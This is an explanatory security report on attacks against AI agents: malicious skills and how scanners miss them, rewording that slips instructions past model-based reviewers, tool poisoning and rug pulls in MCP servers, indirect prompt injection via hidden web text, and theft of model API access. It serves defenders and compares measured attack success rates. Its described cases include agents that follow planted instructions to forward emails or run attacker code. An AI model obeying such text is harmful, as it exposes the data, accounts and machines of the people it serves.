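Adding a language model to Cisco's rules more than doubled the share of malicious skills detected but nearly quadrupled the false alarms. Many legitimate skills install programs, run commands or request an access token, and a model can easily misclassify these steps as an attack.

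Sentry's scanner found 97.6% of the attacks through instructions, so the paper's detailed results do not support the claim in its abstract that the strongest scanner "collapses" on such attacks. That description better fits other scanners, such as AI-Infra-Guard, which found 99.2% of the attacks in code but 74.8% of those in instructions. AI-Infra-Guard did worst on skills that slip biased or false content into the agent's answers, finding only 36% of them. ClawHub's money-radar skill, with its commission links, worked in a similar way.

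The ranking changes completely if only the 703 real skills count. VirusTotal found 87.9% of them, because 609 delivered malware, which antivirus engines are good at recognising. It found only three of the 33 real skills that mainly stole credentials. A marketplace that tested VirusTotal only on past attacks would therefore overestimate how well it would detect new ones.

VirusTotal's very low rate of false alarms also calls for caution, because the harmless skills were the most downloaded ones on ClawHub that had passed the marketplace's screening. That screening includes VirusTotal, so it had probably already removed skills that VirusTotal would have flagged. The researchers did not check all 4,000 harmless skills by hand, so a few of the "false alarms" in the table may be correct detections.

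Combining several scanners helps less than one might expect. Guo and colleagues combined the best skill scanners with tools for checking software packages and for detecting prompt injection. When they flagged a skill only if all three tools agreed, false alarms fell below 2%, but they found only about 36% of the malicious skills. When they flagged a skill if any one tool did, they could find every malicious skill only by also flagging almost every harmless one.

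To improve the analysis, Wang and colleagues built MALSKILLS, a scanner that lists the sensitive operations in all of a skill's files and traces how data passes between them. In the troubleshooting example, it would connect the credentials in the settings file to the upload in the script. The scanner then uses a language model to assess whether the whole sequence makes sense for the task.

On a test set of 100 malicious and 100 popular harmless skills, MALSKILLS found 92 of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged five of the harmless ones. Cisco's scanner found 93 and wrongly flagged 22. The same team designed MALSKILLS and the test, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. The results also depended heavily on the model MALSKILLS used. The figures above are for GPT-5.3-Codex. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, MALSKILLS found only 70 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 14 harmless ones.

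MASB, one of the competing tools, includes a sandbox but found only nine of the 100. This is weak evidence against sandboxes because MASB first filters skills with fixed rules, and Wang and colleagues attribute much of the result to that filter.

### Why most alarms can be false

Because malicious skills are rare, even an accurate scanner can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a hypothetical marketplace has 10,000 skills, 1% of them malicious, and its scanner catches 95% of the malicious skills and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. The scanner would flag 95 malicious skills and 198 harmless ones.

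- Of the 100 malicious skills, the scanner finds 95 and misses five.
- Of the 9,900 harmless skills, it wrongly flags 198.
- It therefore raises 293 alarms, and only 32% of them are correct.

At ten minutes per alarm, a person would need about 49 hours to check them all. At the rates Guo and colleagues measured for Sentry's scanner, the same marketplace would get 98 correct alarms and about 2,300 false ones. At VirusTotal's rates, it would get about 22 correct alarms and ten false ones, but 78 malicious skills would stay online.

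The assumed 1% is a plausible order of magnitude. Guo and colleagues cite Snyk's count of 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills, or nearly 2%. Estimates of the share of skills with security problems are much higher, but they include honest mistakes. For example, *Technical Report* (2026), a study of threats in the skill ecosystem, found at least one critical issue in 13.4% of skills.

Wang and colleagues ran MALSKILLS on 150,108 skills from seven registries. It flagged 620, and their manual review confirmed 400 as malicious. The share of correct alarms was 65%, compared with 95% on the test set, because malicious skills are much rarer in the registries than in the test set, where they made up half. The scanner wrongly flagged 220 skills, far fewer than the 7,500 or so expected from the test's false-alarm rate of 5%, perhaps because the popular skills in the test were more complicated than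 average. Nobody knows how many malicious skills it missed.

Of the 400 confirmed skills, 262 were in ClawHub, Skills Directory and skills.sh, three platforms that already had some form of security check. The researchers reported the skills to the platforms and were awaiting a response when they published.

Scanners can leave users with many false alarms to check. In *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, Alfred and Bob (2026) ran only the static analysis in NVIDIA's SkillSpector on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files at a small firm. They read all 276 findings of high or critical severity, and none identified anything malicious. Seven correctly described a risky setting or practice, and the other 269 were mistakes. For example, the scanner flagged the firm's own security tools because they contained the patterns they were meant to block.

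The firm kept the scanner anyway. It had blocked nine of the ten malicious skills that staff planted as a test, and after the first review they needed alerts only for new findings. A company with a hundred skills can manage this, but a marketplace that receives hundreds of new skills a day would need far more staff.

### What an author can change with wording alone

*Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (Saha, Faghih and Feizi, 2026) studies how much an attacker can achieve by editing only the text of the main skill file. It tests how edits to 100 popular skills from ClawHub affect search results, an agent's choice between skills and the scanner's verdict.

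Many marketplaces rank skills by how close their text is in meaning to the user's search. The researchers added a passage optimised for a typical search to a skill's file. The passage was about 1% of an average file's length. With a search model from OpenAI, the altered skill scored higher than the original in 86% of cases. It also reached the top ten in 80% of cases when it competed with the 20 leading skills in its category.

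ClawHub's ranking takes downloads into account too, so the team repeated the test with a formula modelled on it:

score = word match + similarity of meaning + 0.08 × log(1 + downloads)

The score uses the logarithm of downloads, so each tenfold increase adds about the same amount, which limits the advantage of very popular skills. An altered skill with an average number of downloads beat the unaltered version in 74% of cases. An altered skill with no downloads beat newly published skills in 94% of cases, but in only 40% an hour later, when those skills had begun to collect downloads.

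In the second experiment, an agent chose between two skills that did the same thing. One skill's description had an extra sentence with an exaggeration of the skill's abilities, an instruction to prefer it, or a claim that it was trustworthy or recently updated. The four models tested chose that skill in 77.6% of trials on average, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The third experiment used a local copy of ClawHub's review process, with static rules, a language model and VirusTotal. Saha and colleagues inserted 94 malicious instructions into skills that had passed all three checks. When they wrote the instructions openly, the process flagged every one, but about 32% only as "suspicious". Users could still have installed those skills under a policy like ClawHub's, which blocks skills labelled "malicious" but shows a warning for suspicious ones.

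The researchers then disguised the instructions in several ways. When they told the reviewing model to ignore its criteria, 36.5% of the skills were not blocked, hardly more than with no disguise. When they rewrote the instructions in the language of routine office work, 73.9% got through. The most effective method exploited a limit on how much of a long file the model received. None of the skills that used this method were blocked, and 87.1% got a clean verdict. A marketplace can prevent this by having the model review the whole file in parts.

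Blocking suspicious skills as well would stop many of the others, but it might also remove many legitimate ones, since only 47 of the 100 popular skills in the study were in English and received a clean verdict from all three checks. The experiment also measured only what the reviewers concluded, and an instruction vague enough to pass review may be too vague for an agent to carry out.

Real attackers also hide instructions. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026) analysed 35,878 skills and reported that some malicious ones contain instructions meant to escape a reviewer's notice. Results from Guo and colleagues suggest that hiding text puts the attacker at a disadvantage. They could confirm an effect on the agent for only 62.5% of the skills they generated with text that a human reader would not see, compared with 89.7% of those with a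 consistent cover story. Both figures include cases in which the agent noticed the attack and refused. A marketplace can also reveal invisible text automatically, but this does not expose an attack that relies on a well-written cover story in visible text.

### When the content changes after the check

A verdict applies only to a skill as it was when it was checked. Of more than 60,000 skills ESET had scanned, 28% were updates to existing ones, so a marketplace has to scan the same skill repeatedly. Even repeated scanning is not enough if the skill tells the agent to fetch instructions from a website, because the author can change the website without changing the skill.

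In June 2026 the security company AIR demonstrated this with a skill called brand-landingpage, which offered to design a web page for the user's brand. The skill relied on Stitch, a real Google design tool, and told the agent to follow the online documentation to install Stitch. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) found no harmful line in the file. However, the documentation link led to a website that AIR controlled, with a name resembling that of Google's product.

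The skill passed every scanner AIR tried, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's (Constantin, 2026, *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*). AIR then replaced the content behind the link. An agent that followed the new instructions sent AIR the user's email address and did nothing else. The Hacker News (2026) reports that AIR promoted the skill through a popular marketplace and an Instagram ad, and that the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts.

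That number comes from AIR, which sells products that protect against such attacks. In *Plugin4Shell*, a September report, AIR writes that it "seized control" of the agents, but collecting an email address doesn't support so strong a claim. Hoppe confirmed the central part of the account from records on GitHub, where the skill had passed a review by the maintainers of a popular collection. The skill was still there three months after AIR revealed the experiment.

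A better scanner would not have helped much, because the linked page was harmless when scanners could have checked it. Every step in the skill is also normal advice for using a new tool. A reviewer could have caught the skill by checking who owned the website, or by refusing any skill that tells the agent to follow installation instructions on an outside page. Refusing all such skills would also exclude many legitimate ones that link to outside pages only so the agent reads current documentation.

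### When the pinned version is not the one installed

Pinning should protect users from an author who changes a plugin after review. The marketplace pins a plugin by recording the identifier of one version in the author's code repository. GitHub's documentation for its Copilot assistant said that later changes to the repository would not affect a pinned plugin.

In September, AIR reported that this protection had failed in four coding assistants: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. It named the flaw Plugin4Shell. The assistants requested the pinned version but did not check that they had received it. Someone who controlled the repository could label different code so that the assistant mistook it for the pinned version. The marketplace's record stayed the same, so the pin still appeared to work.

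The attacker needs control of the plugin's repository, for example through a stolen account. AIR says this is common enough to matter, and reports that 925 skills, used by 134,000 agents, were hijacked through takeovers of their repositories. If the assistant updates the plugin automatically, the user then doesn't have to click on anything.

AIR told the four makers about the flaw in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared its account with the makers' own pages on 27 September.

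| Assistant | Status on 27 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, from June |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned; Google is retiring it for most users |

Digital Matters points out that the release notes for the corrected version of Claude Code did not mention the fix. A company that uses release notes to decide which updates are urgent could have stayed on the vulnerable version for months.

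AIR's headline figure of millions of affected agents seems to cover everyone who uses the four products, but the number at real risk was probably much smaller. AIR explains that a marketplace can prevent the main form of the attack by accepting only plugins stored on GitHub, because GitHub does not allow the misleading labels. This does not help users of Gemini CLI, where the flaw took a different form.

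Fixing Plugin4Shell makes pinning work as intended, but a correctly pinned copy of AIR's brand-landingpage skill would still have sent agents to the website that AIR had changed, because the pin covers only the skill's files and not anything they link to.

### What scanning achieves, and the case for signing

In the illustrative marketplace, one skill in 100 is malicious before the scan. Among the skills that pass, about one in 1,900 is malicious (five in 9,707). Scanning therefore greatly reduces the risk for a user who installs a few skills, even though most of the alarms were false. It also forces attackers to give up easy methods, such as uploading hundreds of copies of known malware. A passed scan should count as one piece of evidence about a skill, and a user still needs other reasons to trust the publisher.

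A digital signature can help with this. The publisher signs a skill with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to verify that the holder of the secret key signed these exact files. If an agent made this check on the files it received, an attacker who had taken over only the repository could not pass off other code as the publisher's. Saha and colleagues recommend signed statements about skills, public logs of what publishers release, and a way to revoke a skill. Researchers could use the logs to notice if a publisher gave reviewers one version and users another.

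Names are a poor substitute for this kind of proof. Claude Code can warn that a plugin's name resembles the name of an Anthropic plugin, but according to Anthropic, it still installs plugins whose names its authoring commands would reject.

Knowing who published a skill also makes it easier to act when the skill turns out to be malicious. As in Antiy's count, two accounts had published most of the real malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected (569 of 703), so a marketplace that found one bad skill from either account had good reason to suspend that account's other skills. This works only if banned publishers cannot quickly return under new names, which requires some identity verification. Stricter verification would also discourage some honest authors.

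A valid signature does not mean a skill is safe. LiteLLM's malicious release of October 2026 had one. A dishonest publisher can also sign a harmful skill, although the signature then links the skill to the publisher's other work.

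## How can a connected tool or a piece of text take over an agent?

A signature shows who published a skill, but agents also read unsigned material such as emails, web pages and bug reports. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in such material and waits for an agent to read it. Unlike rules files and skills, which are supposed to contain instructions, a web page or an email is supposed to give the agent only information.

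### How a web page can give an agent orders

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to look up a caterer's opening hours and add a lunch to her calendar. The caterer's page contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for AI assistants to add a weekly reminder to buy lemon cake.

1. The agent fetches the page and extracts its text, including the line that the manager cannot see.
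2. The agent's software adds this text to the model's context, after the manager's request.
3. The model works out the next action from everything in the context, and may treat the cake as part of the task.
4. The model writes a request to the calendar tool, and the software carries it out through the manager's account.

The calendar records the reminder as if the manager had made it. The caterer needed no password. The injection is called "indirect" because the caterer never communicated with the agent directly.

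Anthropic's September 2026 safety report on Claude Fable 5.1 gives a more harmful example. An email contains a hidden request for the last month of internal messages, and an agent that summarises the inbox forwards them. The attacker doesn't have to choose a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which users try to make a model break its own rules. Developers who confuse the two may ignore prompt injection because they see a jailbroken model's embarrassing answers as the model company's problem, but prompt injection harms the developers' own users.

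### Why databases can separate instructions from data

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. A shop's website might paste a customer's search term into a database command. If the customer types SQL, the language these commands are written in, the database may run it.

Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by having the website send the command with a placeholder and supply the search term separately. The database interprets the command before filling the placeholder, so it treats the search term only as a value to look up. If a customer types a valid SQL command, the database just looks for a product with that name.

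A database can enforce a separation between commands and data, but a language model has no equivalent. The software joins the developer's rules, the user's request and the text of a web page into one sequence of tokens. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give some parts priority. However, the model learns this priority from examples and nothing enforces it, so an attack with unfamiliar wording may still succeed.

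Models also can't ignore every instruction in a document, because a user may ask an agent to follow the installation steps on a web page. Those steps are both data and instructions. Whether the agent should follow a sentence depends on what the user wanted, which the software around the model cannot easily determine.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison describes three abilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent, and calls them the "lethal trifecta":

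- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to send data out

In a 2025 case, GitHub's official MCP server let an agent read issue reports that anyone could file on a public project, open the user's private code repositories, and publish a proposed code change. An attacker could therefore request private information in an issue report and read it in the proposed change.

Removing any one of these abilities stops the attack. Without private data, the agent has nothing worth stealing. Without untrusted content, the attacker cannot reach the model, and without a way to send data out, the agent may collect secrets but cannot deliver them. Most companies that fixed such flaws in their products blocked the agent from sending data out. This can be hard because an agent can leak data by loading an image from the attacker's website, with the stolen text in the image's address.

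In 2025, the security company PromptArmor demonstrated a complete attack on Antigravity, Google's program for writing software with agents. A web page made to look like a technical guide contained hidden instructions in letters one pixel high (Willison, 2025). Google's Gemini model followed them, collecting passwords and code from the user's project and using a browser agent to send them to a malicious site.

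The trifecta concerns data theft, so removing one of its three elements does not prevent every kind of harm. The lemon cake reminder worked without private data or a way to send data out. An agent that can delete files or make payments could do serious damage under the same conditions, so its owner also has to limit what it can change.

### What a malicious MCP server can do

Companies can block a route for leaking data in their own products, but MCP lets users combine tools from different suppliers. One server may provide private data, another may read web pages, and a third may send messages. Each can be safe alone but unsafe with the others, and no supplier is responsible for the combination.

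A server can also attack the agent itself by putting instructions in the description it supplies for a tool, which is called "tool poisoning". For example, the description of a tool that looks up lunch menus might include an instruction to read a certain file first and include its contents in the request. A user who asked for a menu may see only the tool's name.

In "tool shadowing", one tool's description changes how the agent uses another tool. The lunch tool's description could include an instruction to copy an extra address into every email, even though a separate, legitimate server sends the mail. The malicious server doesn't need access to the email tool, because the model reads both descriptions together and follows the instruction when it writes an email.

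In a "rug pull", the tool changes after the user has approved it. This is especially easy when the server runs on its supplier's machines, because the supplier can change the tool's description without the user installing anything. Pinning a package to one version does not prevent this. The user's application would have to save the approved description and ask for approval again if it changed.

Yang and colleagues write that these three attacks have no analogue in traditional software. That seems right for the first two, which depend on a model reading the description. The third closely resembles the 2018 event-stream attack, in which an update made a trusted package malicious.

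An MCP server can also turn malicious without deceiving the model. In September 2025, Koi reported that postmark-mcp, an npm package that let agents send email, had worked normally until an update added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of each email to an outside address. The agent had called the right tool for the right purpose, so even a perfect defence against prompt injection would not have prevented this. A user could have noticed the change by comparing the new code with the old or by checking the mail service's records.

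Legitimate servers are also a risk if their owners leave them open to strangers without a password. According to Yang and colleagues, individuals and small teams with little security expertise often run AI software such as MCP servers, and frequently expose it directly to untrusted networks. The server's code may also have ordinary flaws, such as running part of a request as a command on the machine. Decoys run by Pillar Security and Wiz recorded attackers looking for such servers.

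### A security review that ran the attacker's code

One demonstration from 2026 used none of these connections. In AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief*, a developer asks a coding assistant to check whether an open-source library is secure, a sensible precaution that companies increasingly use AI for.

The attack needed only the library itself. The researchers spread injected instructions through its source code, where the assistant would find them during the review. The assistant then ran code the attacker had chosen on the developer's machine.

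The attack worked on Anthropic's Claude Code with three models (Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8) and on OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Both assistants ran with their standard settings in a mode that approves many actions automatically. The attack used no configuration file and no malicious skill, plugin or MCP server, so installing add-ons only from trusted sources would not have stopped it.

This was a test by researchers, so it doesn't show how often criminals do this. But it does show that code review can't avoid one part of the trifecta, since a reviewer has to read code that nobody trusts yet. The other two parts are easier to remove, by doing the review in a sandbox with no passwords or internet access.

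### How often attacks succeed

Testers usually report an attack success rate. The number of attempts matters, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The security company Gray Swan runs a widely used test with government institutes and model developers. It uses attacks that people devised in public competitions, with goals such as stealing data or making payments. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results from July. A single attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. If the attempts were independent, the second figure would be about 38%. They are not independent, probably because a model that resists an attack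 in one situation tends to keep resisting similar attacks in that situation.

In the same July results, Claude Opus 5 had a rate of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% for 15. By September, Gray Swan's test had 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and Anthropic's report included nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks. The rates for Opus 5 rose to 0.4% and 4.8%. The new attacks are the most likely reason for the increase, which suggests that a good score can become outdated within weeks.

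Fable 5.1 did best in September, at 0.1% for one attempt, 0.7% for ten and 1.0% for 15. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% with 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Even at a rate of 0.1%, an attacker who sent an email of average effectiveness to a thousand inboxes could expect one agent to obey it. At 3.1%, the attacker could expect 31 to obey.

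These attacks were fixed in advance, but Anthropic also reports tests with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its failures. Shade trained on 40 coding scenarios and then attacked each one 200 times. The table shows the share of all attempts that succeeded when the models used extended reasoning. The "probes" are an extra safeguard that checks tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them.

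| Model | Earlier version of Shade | Stronger version | Stronger version, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Even with probes, the stronger attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios against Fable 5.1 and in all 40 against Opus 5. Anthropic considers the test deliberately generous to the attacker, who practised on the exact scenarios. A real attacker usually doesn't know the victim's set-up, and making 200 attempts might attract attention. The test is best read as a measure of what a very well-prepared attacker could do.

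Fable 5.1's result also shows that a safeguard against using AI for cyberattacks made the agent itself easier to attack. When a filter detects a possible cyberattack, it passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. This happened to about 64% of requests in the stronger test. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Opus 4.8 is also one of the models that AI Now Institute's researchers deceived during a security review, a task that might well trigger such a filter.

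Results also vary with the kind of task. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In September, Shade made 200 attempts in each of 14 screen-based scenarios and succeeded against Fable 5.1 in two of them, or 14%. This looks like progress on screen-based tasks, though the two tests may have differed in other ways.

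A newer test covers more companies. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, from November 2026, hides attacks in long office tasks, such as analysing a portfolio of bonds, and allows five attempts. These are nine of its 22 results:

| Model | Attack success rate, five attempts | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
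| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

Google's models lead here, whereas Claude models led in Anthropic's report. The rankings don't necessarily conflict, because the best-placed rival in Anthropic's report was an older Gemini model. The margins of error for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 overlap, so their order is uncertain, but the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be due to chance. Newer models are not always safer. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, did worse than its predecessor Kimi K3, at 31.4%. PromptArmor sells AI security and promotes its test as the hardest available, so its high rates need as much caution as the low rates developers report for their own models.

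### Containment or cure

Anthropic's case for containment depends on combining safeguards. In Claude Code's auto mode, probes check what goes into the model and a second filter checks the actions that come out, so an attack has to get past both. According to Willison, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test this arrangement on 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

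Claude Code's auto mode became the default in August. On 26 August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack that got Claude Code with Opus 5 to run a planted file in this mode. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reports that Rehberger had a success rate of 80% and that, in a few cases, auto mode stopped the agent from shutting down the harmful code. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, gives the counts behind that rate. Rehberger's main attack worked in three of five runs, and two versions of a second attack worked in three of five and four of five.

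Four successes in five runs are enough to show that the attack works, but they are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to 99%. The 720 failures are strong evidence about the 72 scenarios tested, each repeated ten times, but weaker evidence about an attack outside that set. Both results can be correct, but a company that expects a determined attacker should give more weight to Rehberger's.

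Willison takes a similar view of products that promise to catch 95% of attacks. He calls 95% a failing grade in web security. An attacker can keep changing the wording until something gets through. Schneier considers prevention impossible in general but sees great improvement in specific cases. A reader's comment under his post objects that the paper behind the claim of impossibility concerns jailbreaks, and that a different kind of model might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't help people who have to run today's agents.

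In a stricter form of containment, the software can set the permitted actions before the agent reads anything untrusted, so the model does not have to recognise an attack. The office manager asked for one lunch in her calendar, so the software would reject a weekly cake reminder whatever the model wrote. But the caterer's page could still make the agent enter the lunch at the wrong time, because the manager had permitted that entry. Setting the actions in advance also makes an agent less flexible, since it could no longer act on something useful that it discovered along the way. Willison points to published designs for developers who want to limit injection in their applications, but notes that these do not help users who connect tools themselves.

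## How can a security team protect its AI accounts and computing power?

Theft of model access is easier to prevent than prompt injection, because ordinary software can enforce exact rules about who may call a model, from where, and how much they may spend. Prompt injection is hard to stop because the model itself has to determine which text to treat as instructions. A security team can interrupt a theft at several points after a key leaks and before the bill arrives.

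### Making stolen keys less useful

An ordinary API key works until its owner cancels it. Unit 42 recommends replacing long-lived keys with short-lived tokens. A program identifies itself to a login service, receives a token that lasts, say, an hour, and requests a new one when it expires. A thief who finds the token the next day cannot use it. In the Stony Brook experiment, thieves waited weeks before draining OpenAI keys, by which time one-hour tokens would have expired.

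Short-lived tokens protect less well against fast thieves, such as the bots in the same experiment. They also fail if the thief controls an account that can issue new ones. Attackers did this in some of Google's cases, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026). A team therefore also has to restrict who may create tokens and keys. The main drawback is the work of changing every program that contains a fixed key. Those programs will then stop working if the login service fails.

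Where fixed keys remain, a secret scanner can search code for text that looks like a key. It helps most if it runs before the code leaves the developer's machine, because somebody has to cancel any key that is already public. LiteLLM's team failed to cancel its master key before the October attack.

Sugue reports that Google also recommends restricting each key to certain models and amounts of use. Unit 42 recommends network boundaries as well, so that a key works only from the company's own systems. A reseller who copied the key could not then use it from a proxy elsewhere. But such a rule can also lock out travelling staff, or a program that moves to a new address.

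Google recommends multi-factor authentication that resists phishing. This protects the login, but a thief who obtains an active session token can skip it, as happened with the fake group page for AI users.

### Rules that an intruder cannot change

The best evidence for any of these measures comes from a failed attack that Wiz found in November 2024. The attacker, whom Wiz tracks as JINX-2401, used stolen AWS access keys to try to run models on Amazon Bedrock. Wiz's *New Developments in LLM Hijacking Activity* describes what happened in two environments.

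In one case, the stolen identity could neither call models nor create new users. In the other, it had full administrator permissions, but its first calls to the models also failed. The attacker then created a new user with a key and a policy that allowed model calls, and gave the user access to the web console, probably to complete the agreement that some models require. The request for access to the models failed, as did further calls to them. Creating two more users didn't help.

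The obstacle was a set of service control policies, which an organisation with many AWS accounts can use to limit what anyone in an account may do. An administrator can grant a user permission to call a model, but the call still fails if the organisation's policy forbids it.

In May 2026, an attacker had a long-term access key for a cloud identity, but the cloud service initially refused access to its models. The attacker was able to remove this block from inside the account. Business Standard (2026), citing a case study by the security company CrowdStrike, reports that the attacker obtained temporary credentials, raised the account's permissions and completed the missing steps in the administrative console. The attacker then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before throttling began, according to SiliconANGLE.

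Wiz recommends that organisations block Bedrock in all their accounts if they don't use it, and otherwise allow it only where they need it. For organisations that don't use Bedrock, this has almost no downside and prevents thefts in which intruders switch on AI services the victim has never used. In organisations that do, a developer who wants to try a new model has to wait for someone to change the policy. JINX-2401 is a single case, so it can't show how often such policies stop intruders. The policies also work only if the organisation protects the few accounts that can edit them.

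### Closing servers and hardening gateways

Provider policies do not protect a model server that the company runs itself. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* advises setting Ollama and similar programs to accept connections only from their own machine if nobody needs to reach them from another one. This is free, but the team should test from outside its network that the server is unreachable, because Docker can expose a server that appears to be behind a firewall.

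If other computers need access to the model, Kaspersky recommends encrypting connections, accepting them only from listed addresses, and requiring a login with short-lived tokens rather than an API key alone. The login lets the company see which employee or program made each request. Someone has to maintain the login system, which may be why so many small test servers don't have one.

A server that is open to the internet for only an afternoon is still at risk. Kaspersky describes an experiment from April 2026 in which a researcher disguised a Raspberry Pi, a cheap, small computer, as a powerful AI server. The search engine Shodan found it within three hours, and strangers began checking what it could do about an hour later. In the last week of the month-long test, visitors tried to use the supposed model 175 times. One wanted an erotic novel, and another tried to reach Anthropic's models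 through the server.

An AI gateway reduces the number of places where provider keys can leak, because developers receive only virtual keys. If the gateway is reachable only from inside the company, a leaked virtual key is of little use to an outsider. Unit 42 recommends combining a gateway with verified identities for the programs that use it, although its parent company sells both.

The gateway itself then needs the strongest protection. The attacks on LiteLLM suggest what to do first:

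- Keep the administration page off the internet and replace the default password.
- Install fixes for serious security flaws within hours.
- Remove cloud permissions that the gateway does not need.
- Give connected MCP servers their own tokens, as Kaspersky advises, so that one stolen token does not open everything.

To avoid installing a poisoned release automatically, the team can pin the gateway's version and apply announced security fixes by hand.

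### Logs and signs of hijacking

To notice an intruder who gets past these barriers, the team needs a log of changes to the account, such as new users, and a log of calls to models. Full call logs contain prompts and answers, so they can expose confidential material if an intruder reads them. The caller's identity and the call's model, region, time and number of tokens are usually enough for detection.

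Unit 42 found that thieves with privileged accounts can remove billing limits and turn off alerts and logging. The policy JINX-2401 created included permission to read Bedrock's logging settings, which would have let the attacker check whether the victim was recording model calls. Security teams should therefore send a copy of the logs to a separate account that an intruder cannot reach from the first.

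Signs of hijacking include:

- somebody activating an AI service, or requesting access to a model, that no team asked for
- calls in a region, or to a model, that the company does not normally use
- many refused calls in a row, or requests that limit the reply to a few tokens
- a sudden rise in volume, especially from an identity that has never called a model
- new users, keys or policies that grant access to models
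- changes to logging, alerts or spending limits
- on a self-hosted server, unfamiliar model names or busy processors when nobody is working

Specific names are less reliable signs of an attack than actions such as trying to change the logging settings, which is suspicious whoever does it. The attacker JINX-2401 gave every new user a name of six letters and three digits, and called its policy "New_Policy". Searching for these names finds that attacker's old traces, but anyone can choose other names.

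### Alerts and hard limits

Many products described as budgets only send alerts and don't stop spending. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes spend alerts, which let traffic continue, from hard limits, which make further requests fail. According to the software company Torii, OpenAI removed its hard limit earlier in 2026 and restored it on 22 July, so advice from the first half of the year may be out of date.

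By early December 2026, the main providers all had at least one control that could stop use. The conditions for these controls are on OpenAI's page and in Anthropic's *Rate limits*, Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, Microsoft's *Cost controls overview (preview)* (2026) and AWS's *Create a spend limit in Amazon Settings*.

| Provider | What stops use | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Monthly limit for an organisation or project | The customer has to turn on enforcement |
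| Anthropic | Monthly limit for an organisation or workspace, plus automatic caps of $500, $1,000 or $200,000 depending on the customer's tier | Customers with custom terms have no automatic cap |
| Google Cloud | Monthly cap on one service in one project | It does not cover other projects |
| Microsoft | Thresholds that block new requests for a project, model or agent | Still a preview in November |
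| AWS | Monthly limit that pauses a whole project | Available to a limited number of customers |

On 1 December, AWS also announced Bedrock Gateway. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock新增成本控制与智能路由功能* (2026), a press release in Chinese, describes per-user and per-group dollar budgets that take effect before a request reaches the model. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) calls the feature a preview.

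AWS customers without access to these products can build their own limit. AWS re:Post's *Governing Amazon Bedrock Costs* explains how to connect a budget to a small program that denies a team's role access to the models once the budget is spent. This limits a colleague who overspends, but a thief may get around it. The denial applies to one role, so it doesn't affect a new user the thief creates. The budget also counts only use that carries the team's label, which a thief who calls the model directly may leave out. An account-wide policy would close both gaps.

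Google's caps have a similar gap. A cap on an existing project would not cover other projects that attackers link to the victim's billing account, as in the case Duggan described. Only a few closely protected accounts should therefore be able to create projects, link them to the billing account or change limits.

### What a delay costs

A spending limit takes effect only after the provider has counted the spending. Caps for the Gemini API have a delay of about ten minutes, according to Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*. Convective's *How to Cap AWS Spending When AWS Has No Hard Limit* says the data behind AWS Budgets updates up to three times a day.

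Google has reported thefts of over $100,000 in a day. That is about $4,170 an hour, or $69 a minute. At a steady $100,000 a day, the delay alone would cost:

| Time before use stops | Cost of the delay |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | About $690 |
| 15 minutes | About $1,040 |
| 1 hour | About $4,170 |
| 8 hours | About $33,300 |
| 24 hours | $100,000 |

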